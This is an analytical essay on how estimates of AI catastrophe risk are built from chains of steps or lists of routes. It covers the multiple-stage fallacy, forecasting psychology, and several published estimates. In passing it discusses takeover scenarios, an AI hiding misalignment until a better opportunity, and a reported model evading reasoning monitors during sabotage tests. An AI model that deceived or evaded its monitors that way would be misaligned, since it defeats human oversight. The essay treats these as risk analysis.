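Baum and colleagues weighted each man's arguments by how plausible they found them and got about 25%. For simplicity, they assumed that the other three conditions were certain, including that someone creates a seed AI, although they thought that one was far from certain. They warn that the results are mainly illustrative and could be too high by several orders of magnitude.

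They also show how separate branches can interact. Cutting an AI off from the outside world should make it easier to contain, but might also stop it from learning what people value. Developers who improved the first number in the table could therefore make the second worse.

### A tree that covers every AGI catastrophe

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest asked about the risk from loss of control over AGI. One entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimated that risk at about 6% for AGI developed by 2070. It argued that estimating this route alone was a mistake, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. It therefore started with the total risk from all AGI-related catastrophes and divided it into parts.

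They put the chance of any such catastrophe at 26% if AGI arrives by 2070. They then divided these catastrophes by four questions, each with two answers, which gives 16 groups:

- Is competition between developers or countries intense or mild?
- Does AI go from human-level to far beyond it quickly or slowly?
- Does one AI system dominate, or are there several?
- Is the AI misaligned or aligned?

The probability of each answer depends on the earlier answers. For example, they gave intense competition a probability of 60%, a fast takeoff 50% given intense competition, a single dominant system 60% given both, and misalignment 70% given all three. Multiplying these gives 12.6%, so about one AGI catastrophe in eight would be of this kind.

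For each group, they estimated how often people would have lost control of the AGI and how often humanity could recover. Adding up the groups gave the following results, with small rounding differences.

| If AGI arrives by 2070 | With loss of control | Without loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
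| Any catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The entry mislabels the 5.7% as the probability of existential catastrophe *given* loss of control. It is the probability that both happen if AGI arrives. The table implies that if a loss-of-control catastrophe happens, it has a 5.7 / 9.1 = 63% chance of being existential. For other AGI catastrophes, the chance is about 36%, but they are likely enough to contribute slightly more existential risk than loss of control does.

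AGI exists in every cell of the table. "Without loss of control" covers cases such as people using an obedient AGI to engineer a pandemic, or an AGI making nuclear war more likely without escaping anyone's control. The 6.0% therefore isn't an estimate of the no-AGI term. The entrants used a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, so the table implies a risk of 0.65 × 11.7% = 7.6%. Any risk from futures without AGI would be added to that.

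The 26% estimate is poorly supported. The entrants derived it by adjusting Metaculus forecasts that weren't conditional on AGI, using the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when AGI might arrive. Dividing the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by the chance of AGI gives the right conditional risk only if no AI catastrophe happens without AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecasts implied a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe, including 2 percentage points from futures without AGI. With a 65% chance of AGI, simple division gives 26%, but the correct figure is 15 / 65, or 23%.

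Most of the other inputs are the entrants' own judgements, informed by the literature. They thought a pandemic that killed 95% of people could end civilisation for good, because the survivors would have no fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. RAND's extinction test is far more demanding, so someone who accepted it would put many of the entry's existential catastrophes in the recoverable row.

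A commenter objected that existing biosecurity measures should work against a pandemic engineered with AI if nobody had lost control of the AI. The entrants replied that AI might create highly novel strains and speed up the work. The commenter also pointed out that they had ignored cyberattacks. The entrants conceded that they hadn't thought about cyberattacks, and said they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work.

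Omitting cyberattacks affects the results less directly than it would in a list of routes, because if the 26% really covers every AGI catastrophe, it already includes them. Considering them could still change how much of the 26% involves loss of control and how much is recoverable.

### Many projects, each with a small risk

The second kind of disjunction concerns repeated projects. One proponent of this view argues that catastrophe from any particular project is conjunctive, while catastrophe across all projects is disjunctive. For the first AGI project to cause a catastrophe directly, four things have to happen. The proponent gave rough probabilities for them, each assuming the earlier ones:

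- The AGI pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if it were misaligned: 35%.
- Its developers fail to align it: 25%.
- It gets access to real-world resources, or escapes: 75%.
- It is powerful enough to take over or cause catastrophe, perhaps with the help of other AI systems: 80%.

These multiply to 5.25%. A more pessimistic set (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%) gives about 45%, so humanity would still be slightly more likely than not to survive the first project. But it would then have to survive the other projects. The proponent put the total risk at about 25%.

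If *pᵢ* is the risk from project *i*, assuming humanity has survived the earlier ones, the total risk after *n* projects is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With five independent projects at 5.25% each, the total is 1 − 0.9475⁵ = 23.6%, and with six it is 27.6%. So the proponent's two numbers would be consistent if there were only five or six projects. But the proponent expects a very large number, and at this rate a hundred projects would make catastrophe 99.5% likely. With that many projects, the total can be 25% only if later projects are safer or the projects' outcomes are closely related, and the proponent believes both.

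The following illustrative cases all start with a 5.25% risk from the first project.

| How the projects are related (illustrative) | Total after 6 | Total after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same risk each time | 28% | 99.5% |
| Each is a fifth less risky than the last | 18% | 23% |
| The *n*th project's risk is 5.25% divided by *n* | 12% | 24% |
| A shared cause makes every project risky or every project safe | 14% | 15% |
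| All fail or none do | 5% | 5% |

In the second case, the total never goes much above 23%, however many projects follow. In the third, the risk per project also keeps falling, but too slowly for the total to level off. The total reaches 33% after a thousand projects and would eventually approach 100%. Long-term safety therefore requires the risk per project to fall fast enough that the risks of all future projects add up to a limited amount.

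The shared cause in the fourth case is the difficulty of alignment. There is a 15% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each project has a 35% chance of causing catastrophe. Otherwise, every project is safe. The first project's risk is 0.15 × 35% = 5.25%, but the total risk across all projects can never exceed 15%, because that is the chance that alignment is hard.

People would also learn from surviving. After one safe project, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 15% to 10.3%, which lowers the next project's risk to 3.6%. The risk falls even though safety techniques haven't improved, because the first project's success is evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. A project that seems to have gone well is weaker evidence if a system can hide its misalignment while it waits for a better opportunity.

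The proponent gives other reasons why later projects could be safer. Developers could learn how to align AI through practice, and aligned AGIs could help with the research, monitor other systems and fight off misaligned ones. But developers outside the leading laboratories may be less careful, so wider access to the technology could raise the risk again. Sotala adds that one disaster could disrupt institutions and leave people less able to prevent the next. Projects are connected differently in his "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, where several misaligned systems attack people prematurely because each fears that a stronger rival will act first. Each attack would be less likely to succeed, but there could be more of them.

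What counts as a project is also unclear. Ten copies of one model share nearly all of its flaws, so they are much closer to one attempt than to ten. A new model from the same company may share its predecessor's training methods but have abilities that defeat the old safeguards. Multiplying a per-project risk by the number of companies or models would mean little unless we first decided which of them could fail separately.

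### Putting several models into one calculation

Researchers in the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built an interactive version of Carlsmith's six-step chain. Users can enter their own probabilities or select those of his reviewers. They can then combine the result with an "outside view", a judgement based on how similar arguments or events have turned out. For example, humans have displaced other species, which might suggest that AI could displace humans. But past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, perhaps because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent one.

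The reviewers' answers give a median risk of 9.15%, well above the median of just under 3% for the overall estimates they gave Carlsmith, though the model has no result for a few reviewers who were reluctant to use his steps. When the model fits a distribution to the range of answers for each step, half of the resulting risks are below 1% and about a tenth are above 15%.

The model can also add uncertainty to Carlsmith's own answers. As in Bates's simulations, this lowers the median risk, here from 5% to about 0.75%, but barely changes the mean. The MTAIR researchers point out that the effect reverses if survival requires six things to go right. More uncertainty about each then lowers the median chance of survival, which makes catastrophe look more likely. The researchers regard both changes as illusions because the probability of catastrophe is the mean.

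The model has no single answer because its output depends on how much weight the user gives to the chain and to the outside view. It contains only one detailed structure, and the researchers proposed adding another in which survival requires several conditions. Participants in a later workshop agreed that the model should balance the two approaches.

We can illustrate such a balance by averaging Carlsmith's 5% with the 77.5% risk implied by Soares's three-condition example, which wasn't his own estimate. Equal weights give 41%. If Carlsmith's structure gets 90% of the weight, the result is still 12%, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from Soares's structure. Someone who thinks a pessimistic model is probably wrong can't ignore it unless they are very confident that it's wrong.

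Workshop participants also found several routes within Carlsmith's single chain. For instance, an AI might take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. The participants took the premise that alignment is hard to mean that at least one misaligned APS system would exist. Aligned systems might also exist and help with defence. Anyone estimating the later steps therefore has to average over worlds with and without such help, and over different kinds of takeover.

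### Counting a catastrophe twice, or not at all

Suppose a misaligned AI manipulates a dictator into releasing an engineered pathogen. An analyst could list this as loss of control, as misuse or as a pandemic. If the estimates for all three routes include it, adding them counts the same catastrophe three times.

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage and notes that they can occur together. For example, an AI that had slowly acquired a lot of economic power might later find a way to make itself much more capable. The union rule subtracts this overlap, but the analyst must know how large it is.

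Whether to subtract for overlap also depends on what the estimates mean. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe *if no other route does so first*. The chance that at least one causes catastrophe is then about 65%. But if each 10% is the chance that this route is the one that ends humanity's prospects, no two can happen together, so the chances add up to 100%.

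The contest entry avoids this problem by putting every catastrophe in exactly one group. It still needs a rule for mixed cases like the dictator's pathogen. Changing the rule would move risk between the 5.7% and the 6.0%, but the total would stay at 11.7%.

Some catastrophes may not have a main cause. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a category called "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to one event that made AI turn out badly. The essay's guess is that a bad AGI outcome would happen this way. An analyst who assessed each named route separately might miss such a future, because no single factor would be enough to cause it. Another analyst might count it more than once, under every route that contributed.

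Barrett and Baum's larger tree has boxes marked "other" for kinds of seed AI and safety failures that nobody has identified. These boxes help only if the analyst gives them some probability. Suppose the named routes add up to 9%, with overlaps counted once, and cover three-quarters of the true risk. The total is then 12%. An analyst who leaves out the "other" boxes is assuming that the named routes cover all of the risk, although nobody can measure what share they cover.

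A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily better if it mixes likely harms with existential ones. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* rates each scenario separately on how likely it is and how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. A common but survivable harm then adds less to the estimated existential risk than its likelihood alone might suggest.

The definition of existential catastrophe can also exclude a route without anyone noticing. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence with the power to dominate humanity isn't a catastrophe in itself. If it took permanent control and treated people well, this wouldn't count as a catastrophe in their tree. If the definition included permanent disempowerment, the same takeover could be one of the main routes to catastrophe.

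## Does the way a question is split bias the answer?

An analyst can follow the rules of probability and still get a misleading answer, because people's guesses depend on how the question is divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks a long list of required steps can make almost anything look unlikely, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A long list of alternative routes can have the opposite effect. Psychologists have found biases of this kind since the 1970s, but they have also found that people misjudge undivided questions.

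### Three errors

Yudkowsky's fallacy combines three errors, which Jeff Kaufman, blogging as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes before replying to them:

- **Weak conditioning.** Each probability should assume that the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know this tend not to change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.
- **Missing routes.** There may be another way to reach the outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't really required.
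- **Avoiding extremes.** People prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can push the product towards zero. Someone who wants the outcome to look unlikely has a reason to add more.

Weak conditioning can change an estimate enormously. Suppose a jar contains jelly beans of a single colour, equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that the first 100 beans you draw are all blue is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. If you instead treat the draws as independent, you multiply one third by itself 100 times and get a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

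Avoiding extremes does its damage more quietly. Suppose the right probability for some claim is 90%, and a sceptic splits it into 24 stages. Someone who gives each stage 95% may feel quite confident about all of them, but

0.95²⁴ = 29%

The overall probability returns to 90% only if each stage has a probability of about 99.6%. A figure of 95% means more than ten times the chance of failure at each stage, even though the two figures look similar. Few people would think to say 99.6% unless they noticed that passing the early stages made the later ones almost certain.

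### Silver's 2%

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that he gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, for an overall chance of 2% (more precisely, 1.6%).

Trump won the nomination, but this alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The result favours a rival forecaster who had said 20%, because that person gave ten times as much probability to what happened, but we can't tell from it which number was right.

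The forecast looks worse if we consider what it implied partway through. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's probabilities for the last two implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of winning from there, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Silver had expected the party to go to great lengths to avoid nominating Trump. But after failing to stop him through four stages, the party was probably less able to do so than Silver had thought, so Silver's probabilities for the last two stages should have been higher.

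Correcting only this error would have raised the forecast to 0.5⁴ × 0.75 = 4.7%. A much higher estimate would also have required more confidence in Trump's early chances. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that forecasters could have recognised him as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver eventually wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong". He may well have misjudged both the politics and the conditional probabilities.

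### Is multiplying really a fallacy?

Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up this style of reasoning. The obvious reply is that the chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the correct conditional probabilities for required stages can't give a wrong answer. His critics accept that people misuse the method, but think the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leads readers to dismiss any argument with several steps without looking for a mistake.

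Kaufman had himself estimated the chance of success for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called that estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also considered reviving the frozen body directly instead of scanning the brain, but put the chance of that below 0.1%. He agreed that it is hard to imagine success at the earlier steps vividly enough, and that his first version had included too many kinds of "other" failure, with a combined probability of 75%.

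He still thinks staging is usually worth doing because it makes people consider what has to happen and helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. He says businesses do fairly well when they use it to predict how many people will pass through each step towards a purchase. But businesses can measure how many visitors pass each step, and nobody has comparable data on how often people contain a misaligned AI, so the success of sales forecasts only weakly supports multiplying guesses about AI.

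Splitting a question can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. Kaufman imagines someone who gives a 50% chance each to war in general, war with Russia and war with China. These numbers are consistent only if the country would fight both Russia and China or neither. Anyone who doesn't believe that has to change at least one number, and might never have noticed the inconsistency if they had estimated only the overall chance of war.

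### The same error in reverse

Listing alternatives can inflate an estimate, just as listing requirements can shrink it. Suppose ten routes to a disaster each have a 1% chance of happening, and no two can happen together. The total probability is 10%, but an analyst who is reluctant to go below 4% for anything that sounds plausible will estimate 40%. Yudkowsky describes the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

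People seldom add up routes explicitly like this. More often, they call the case for disaster "disjunctive" and list many routes, which makes the total seem high. Such an argument is harder to check than Silver's forecast because it has no individual probabilities to dispute.

Listing everything that must go right for humanity to survive can exaggerate the danger, because each item is another way to fail. Computers can now generate pictures people enjoy, but a sceptic might once have argued that this would never happen, because a program would have to learn to draw hands and birds, choose pleasing colours and arrange everything well. Success at all of these tasks would have looked almost impossible if each had seemed independently difficult, but the tasks were related. Someone as pessimistic as Soares could answer that developers improved these programs through years of harmless failures,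 and that a powerful misaligned AI might not allow a second attempt. That is a reason to worry about AI in particular, which a long list of tasks doesn't provide.

### What the experiments found

Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) examines how people choose between simple and compound bets. Three of the bets illustrate how they chose. Players drew marbles, putting each one back before drawing the next.

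| How to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven tries. Both times they chose the slightly worse bet. A common explanation is that people start from the chance of red on each of the seven draws, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough.

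Bar-Hillel's results count against replacing a chain of steps with an overall impression. They suggest that people who judge a whole chain at once tend to overestimate its probability, and that they underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many ways. Multiplying would have corrected both mistakes. But her participants knew the chance of each draw, while people who estimate AI risk have to guess the probabilities they multiply.

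In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how leaving causes out of a diagram affects people's estimates. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be responsible. The full diagram had six named categories, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for everything else, to which people attributed 7.8% of failures. Other participants saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition or vandalism. Going by the first group's answers, "everything else" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also adjusted too little for the missing categories.

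The researchers also found that dividing one category into two made it seem more important. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built a general theory around such effects in *Support theory*. In one of their studies, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. The average estimate for natural causes as a whole was 58%, but the average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average estimate was 32% for the whole category, but the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

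About 92% of deaths were in fact natural. Unpacking the natural causes therefore brought the estimate closer to the truth, while unpacking the unnatural causes moved it further away. Detail reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, but it can also make them give too much weight to possibilities that were already easy to imagine.

These two studies are direct evidence about lists of routes, but weaker evidence about chains of conditional steps. We can extend them to chains with De Morgan's laws, because a list of six requirements for catastrophe is also a list of six ways to avoid it. Naming each one may make avoidance seem more likely. If so, listing the routes to catastrophe would raise a person's estimate of its probability, while listing the ways to avoid it would lower the same person's estimate.

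### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for the Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities. They took the contest's definition of AGI (AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less) to include physical work and to require deployment at scale by 2043.

| Step by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
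|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
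| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They admit that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", so they ask whether they have overlooked parallel routes or failed to condition properly, and say they have done neither. Their steps don't assume a particular algorithm, and they argue at length for their one strong assumption about hardware, that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor chips.

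They also adjusted many of their probabilities to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. In that case, they expect people to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war. A country that fears losing its economy and military power to a rival's AGI might attack before that happens. Conditioning on success can therefore lower later probabilities as well as raise them, unlike in Silver's forecast.

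The order of the steps is still a problem. If people have already built cheap AGI, cheap robots and enough chips by 2043, then no war or depression stopped them, so the last five probabilities, read literally, should be close to 100%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders presumably mean that the first five steps would happen if nothing derailed them, and they note that a different order might suit some steps better. Making the last five certain raises the total only to 1.1%, because the low result comes mostly from the first five steps, especially the 16% for cost.

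That 16% rests partly on a comparison with the brain, which they estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that, so their range starts at 10¹⁶. A hypothetical language model that uses a trillion parameters for every token (a word or part of one) needs about two trillion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, it performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one-fiftieth of the bottom of that range. If a model of this size could do most human work, 16% would be much too low. No model has been shown to do this, and one that could might need many copies or long reasoning for each task.

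Evidence from 2026 bears on several other steps. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make faster learning more plausible, although learning the rules of a small game isn't the same as learning a profession. Investment has grown very quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that those four companies plan to increase capital spending by 77% in a year, though they still have to turn that money into working chips and power stations.

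The evidence on delay is mixed. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026), but OpenAI abandoned the rollout of Astra's successor over safety concerns. A delay of months would hardly affect a forecast for 2043, but a longer one might.

Overall, this evidence supports higher probabilities for the software steps and probably for chip production. The changes below are illustrative, and each row includes the changes above it.

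| Change to the ten steps (illustrative) | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms are certain | 0.7% |
| Faster learning is certain too | 1.7% |
| Cost has a 50% chance instead of 16% | 5.2% |
| Chips and power have a 90% chance instead of 46% | 10.2% |

The estimate of under 1% now looks too low, since accepting just the first two changes is enough to exceed it. Getting well above 10% is still hard without more optimism about robots or the risk of derailment. That difficulty may be due as much to the demanding definition as to any bias from multiplying.

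The definition also makes the estimate less useful for assessing existential risk. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition, even an AI with superhuman abilities isn't transformative AGI if it costs too much to run. But they note that a superintelligence might need to design a lethal virus or nanorobot only once, so its running cost would be irrelevant. Multiplying their 0.4% by the 15% conditional risk from Beckstead's contest gives 0.06%, but this excludes any catastrophe caused by such an expensive system, which would fall under the no-AGI term.

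### Five ways to avoid doom

A later argument about the fallacy concerned superintelligence. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and gave five ways humanity might avoid that fate. Max Harms, who works on alignment, criticised the blogger's estimate in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance it works if the earlier ones fail |
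|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns them well enough | 70% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods and developers use them | 70% |
| Near misses lead people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% |

Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who passes three stages of an election will probably pass the rest, while better methods could still solve alignment if ordinary training hadn't. He said people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs.

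Harms replied that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it conditional. When Bentham's Bulldog explained why better alignment methods might work, he included using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives and training it in many environments. But an estimate for that stage should assume that ordinary training has already failed, so these techniques can't count as a new reason for hope. Harms suggested merging the two alignment stages, whose separate 70% chances of success combine to 91%. Readers can then judge whether 91% seems right for alignment as a whole, which they may find harder to accept than two separate estimates of 70%.

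A commenter objected that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF", a training method based on human feedback, as shorthand for all the usual alignment techniques. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog and accepted the correction. The correction weakens Harms's criticisms of RLHF but strengthens his point about double counting, because if the second stage already includes all the usual techniques, the third stage has to depend on something new.

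The failure of one stage can also be evidence about the people involved. Developers who repeatedly notice problems only after they happen are less likely to prevent the next one. For illustration, if the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the total doubles to 5.2%. If it also lowers the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 30%, the total rises to 9.1%.

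Harms thought the 60% for a shutdown was far too high anyway. He argued that the AI would have to be frightening, and people would have to notice, try to stop it, win, and keep it banned afterwards. Borrowing Bentham's Bulldog's arithmetic, he said that five conditions at 80% each would all hold only about a third of the time. But this argument could be another example of the fallacy he was criticising. A government that noticed the danger and won a fight against the AI would probably be much more than 80% likely to support a ban. His list is useful for showing what a shutdown requires, but his 80% estimates need as much scrutiny as the original 60%.

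Harms gave a better example of how steps that seem reasonable can mislead, by dividing survival over the next century into 100 separate years. A 99% chance of surviving each year sounds cautious, but it implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. A 99.9% chance each year would imply a risk of less than 10%. Nobody's intuition about surviving the year 2093, assuming survival until then, is precise enough to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

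Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out, including misuse, gradual disempowerment and a single dangerous AI in a world where most are aligned. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse and other non-takeover routes a separate 8%, so the 2.6% was not his total for AI risk. His estimate seems to omit catastrophes where alignment mostly succeeds but one system goes wrong. Harms would reduce the argument to two questions: whether people will build superintelligence, and whether things will be fine if they do.

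Splitting the question into fewer stages leaves fewer chances for double counting, but Bentham's Bulldog and Harms would still disagree about alignment if each gave only one number. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 2.9% risk if people build superintelligence. Harms thinks anyone who puts that risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, and he is much more pessimistic himself.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

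Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) to review Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for the project. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

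| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% |

When the forecasters estimated the probability that all six premises were true, the median was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. We would expect this gap if answering in stages had biased them towards low numbers, but multiplying medians can also create a gap when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 80% and 10%, a second gives them 10% and 80%, and a third gives both 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. The median for each premise is 10%,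 and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

To test for the bias more directly, Carlsmith had asked each forecaster whether their product differed from the probability they would have given without the premises, and in which direction. Comparing each person's two estimates avoids the problem with medians, although people who have just worked out a product may find it hard to ignore. His summary doesn't report how many forecasters gave each answer.

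Even the direct estimate of 1% is well below Carlsmith's 5%, so splitting the question can't explain the whole disagreement. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he did and the last three much lower ones. They thought people would probably contain a misaligned AI before it did enormous damage or took over. They were also less sure that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question on which forecasting skill gives them no special authority. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

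He lowered his confidence only somewhat in response. The written reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record.

### Asking with and without AGI

In the same project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave Carlsmith's scenario without assuming that AGI had arrived.

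The superforecasters' two estimates may be consistent, even though the estimate for the part is larger than the estimate for the whole. The 1% covers catastrophes by 2070 and the 2.4% covers catastrophes by 2200, so the extra 130 years could explain the difference. The estimates also concern different systems. The forecasters thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI to be possible by 2070, and Carlsmith says it is a further question whether the two definitions justify so large a gap.

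The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about AI catastrophes without requiring AGI, so its forecasts include futures where AGI never arrives. Superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while experts gave 12%. But a disaster of that size needn't be existential. One participant complained that the forecasters, at least in that person's group, had hardly argued with one another.

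None of these answers gives us the no-AGI term. To find it, a survey would have to ask the same people for the probability of AGI, the risk if AGI arrives and the total risk from AI, with the same deadline and the same definition of catastrophe throughout. The no-AGI term would then be

P(X) − P(A) × P(X | A)

Suppose someone answers 40% for AGI, 6% for the conditional risk and 3% for the total. The first two multiply to 2.4%, which leaves 0.6% for the no-AGI term. A conditional risk of 7% would leave 0.2%, and 8% would make the term negative, which is impossible. Because small changes in the answers affect this term so much, it would be better to ask directly how likely an AI catastrophe is if AGI doesn't arrive. Tversky and Koehler's results suggest that naming this possibility would make people judge it more likely. The survey could allow for this by asking some people for the total first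 and others for the two parts first, then comparing their answers.

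## Does the choice of model change what should be done?

We could know the total risk exactly and still not know how to reduce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. To compare two policies, we need to know how much each would lower the total risk, which depends on how the steps or routes to disaster combine.

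### What one safeguard is worth

In a chain, halving any one conditional probability halves the total if the others stay the same. Carlsmith's 5.1% would fall to about 2.6% whether researchers halved the chance that alignment is much harder or governments halved the chance that power-seeking AI disempowers everyone. But a cut of a given number of percentage points lowers the total more when the step's probability is lower. Taking ten points off his 40% for permanent disempowerment would lower the total by a quarter, while taking ten points off his 95% for the last step would lower it by about a tenth.

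Separate routes behave differently, as these invented cases show.

| Model (illustrative) | Total risk | After halving one part | After removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of two steps, 40% and 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Two routes at 5% that can't both happen | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Two independent routes at 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |

In the last case, closing one route lowers the risk by only 9 percentage points, because the other would probably be fatal anyway. Closing the second then lowers it by 90. Someone who agrees with Soares that survival needs several things to go right should therefore expect a single success to help little, unless the other requirements are nearly met. If instead any one layer can save humanity, the first reliable layer removes most of the risk, leaving less for later ones to remove.

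OpenAI uses layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, the others are supposed to prevent or limit the harm. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. Layers work best together if they fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over the written reasoning that monitors read. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox may also be good at hiding the attempt, so the same gain in ability could weaken both sandboxing and monitoring.

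### When a blocked step has a substitute

The halving rule assumes that people don't find a way around the safeguard. Suppose a company's model refuses to help half the would-be attackers who ask it for laboratory advice, but 60% of those it refuses get similar advice from a freely downloadable model. The number who get help falls by only 20%, though an analyst who looked only at the company's model would expect it to fall by half.

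Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects this kind of substitution. In his July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that open models are improving too steadily for companies to block dangerous biological advice forever, so refusals mainly delay access to it. He wants people to use the delay to develop faster vaccines, better protective equipment, early detection of new viruses and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

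Measures like these help because several routes depend on the same physical steps. Suppose attackers could get advice from a closed model, an open model or a human expert, and each route carried a separate 2% risk. Closing one would lower the total from 6% to 4% at best, since some attackers would switch to another. Screening that halved every attacker's chance of getting the DNA would lower it to 3%. (These figures are also invented.)

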